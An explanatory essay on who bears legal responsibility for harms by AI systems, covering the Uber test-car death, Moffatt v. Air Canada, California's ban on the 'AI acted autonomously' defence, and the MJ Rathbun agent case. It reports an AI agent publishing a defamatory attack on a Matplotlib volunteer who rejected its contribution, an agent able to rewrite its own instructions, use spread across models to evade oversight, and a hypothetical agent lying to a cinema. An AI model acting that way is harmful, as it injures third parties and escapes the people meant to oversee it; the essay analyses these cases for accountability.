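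In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators criticised her, but also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

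Vasquez could probably have prevented the death if she had watched the road, so she deserved some blame. But people are bad at watching a machine for hours in case they have to intervene, and Uber had given her that job. The Lion Air pilots, whom Boeing hadn't told about MCAS, had far less chance to prevent their crash. A person working with a machine is responsible for what it does only if she has the knowledge, time and means to correct it.

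### What courts ask instead

Courts can often decide who must pay without deciding whether a machine has intentions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused him the discount, so he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

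Air Canada said it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the extract that Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, reproduces, the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists the five things the tribunal had to find:

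1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told him through the chatbot was untrue or misleading.
3. It was negligent in telling him this.
4. He relied on the information.
5. He lost money as a result.

None of these is about what the chatbot believed or intended. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The case is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. It was also an easy case, since Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website for its own customers.

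California has gone further by making it law that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a plaintiff blames for a harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill containing this rule became law on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

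The ban leaves other defenses open. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much other people were at fault. A company can't claim that the AI acted by itself, but it can still claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is close to Matthias's argument. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. Similarly, the owner of the loose dog would be liable even if nobody could have predicted its route across the playground.

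Some laws require proof of a state of mind. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation must usually show that the speaker knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If a language model falsely accuses her of several crimes, it did not know in the required sense that the claim was false, so perhaps nobody is liable. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two general ways to close this loophole. Where the law requires an intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. In other cases, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

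Nobody could then reduce their legal duties by replacing a human employee with a program. When a model invents crimes, Ayres and Balkin compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter and test the output, and warn users, although a warning wouldn't excuse careless design. A person who publishes the list would first have to take reasonable steps to check it.

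Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a state of mind partly to protect human freedom, because people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no freedom to protect. One could object that companies can be frightened too, and may stop their models from discussing politicians at all, which would hurt their readers. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law doesn't excuse a person who knowingly spreads falsehoods just because others want to hear them. That answer covers deliberate lies, but much of what a cautious company blocks might be true.

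In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to treat what an AI system does as intentional. Citing evidence that some agents persist in their goals, they propose factors for deciding when courts should do so for a particular legal purpose. But they don't want to make AI systems legal persons, and Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume intentions. Under both proposals, a court can assign intention for a purpose, much as someone playing against a chess program can take the intentional stance without deciding whether the program really wants to win.

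### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, turned it down (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project wants a human involved in every new contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then posted a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh to its blog, accusing him of prejudice. About a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent.

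The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator told Shambaugh they had set the agent up to fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. They left the agent running for six days afterwards.

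The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents with wide permissions. A plain-English file described its personality. The file referred to the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

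Nobody has verified the operator's story. Activity records on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's blog, show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. That suggests a program was doing the work, but not whether somebody had told it to attack. In a later post on The Shamblog, he gave his own odds:

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | What the operator would answer for |
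|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without being told to | 75% | Carelessness in setting it up and supervising it |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The attack itself |
| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | The attack itself |

The operator answers for something in every row. They may not have meant to harm anyone, but they gave a program a public blog, told it to handle disputes without asking, and didn't read what it wrote. A reasonable person could have foreseen that it might publish something harmful about somebody. Once the operator knew about the attack, leaving it online was their own choice.

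The agent's operator could have required approval for each post or switched the agent off. A comment from the agent's account argued that "the operator is responsible" is too simple, because an operator can't correct an agent as a boss corrects an employee. But that is a reason to restrain the agent, just as an owner keeps a dog on a lead.

This agent had several makers. OpenClaw's default file for each agent included the line "You're becoming someone" and an invitation to rewrite the file. OpenClaw's developers could have made agents ask a person before publishing anything about a named individual. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, each maker would answer for reasonable safeguards in its own part. Shambaugh called the attack the first of its kind, so the makers had a better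 excuse for not expecting it in February than they would now.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted the agent's account. The version of its *Terms of Service* that took effect that April says a human must set up any automated account and is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". GitHub disclaims responsibility for what its users post but can remove it. Ayres and Balkin would also hold people responsible for hosting a risky AI program, but this program ran on the operator's own virtual machine. GitHub can more reasonably be held responsible for how it handles complaints and whether anyone can find an account's owner. Its terms require a working email address but usually not a real name, so a victim may know that some human is responsible without knowing who.

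### Two ways to escape blame

Some people worry that talk of agents helps companies and operators avoid blame. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* calls this "responsibility laundering" and proposes that every agent should have a publicly named person who authorises what it may do, can stop it, and answers for it. Legal personhood wouldn't solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that the law has long treated companies, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. The agent MJ Rathbun had no such officeholder, only an operator whose name the public still doesn't know.

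A company can also hide its responsibility by calling its product a mere tool and blaming every failure on the way somebody used it, much as people use the slogan about guns to blame only the shooter. OpenAI could hardly do this when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, because it was both maker and user. Shifting the blame is much easier when the user is a member of the public. California's law doesn't protect that user, since it bars users as well as developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, though she can still argue that the developer was more at fault.

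Suppose Nora's ticket agent gets her a discount by falsely telling the cinema that she is a student. If it has never done anything like this before and she learns of it only at the door, she owes the cinema the difference in price, but the blame belongs mainly to the company that made the agent if it could have caught the problem in testing. If she saw the agent do it last month and left it running because the tickets were cheap, she shares the blame.
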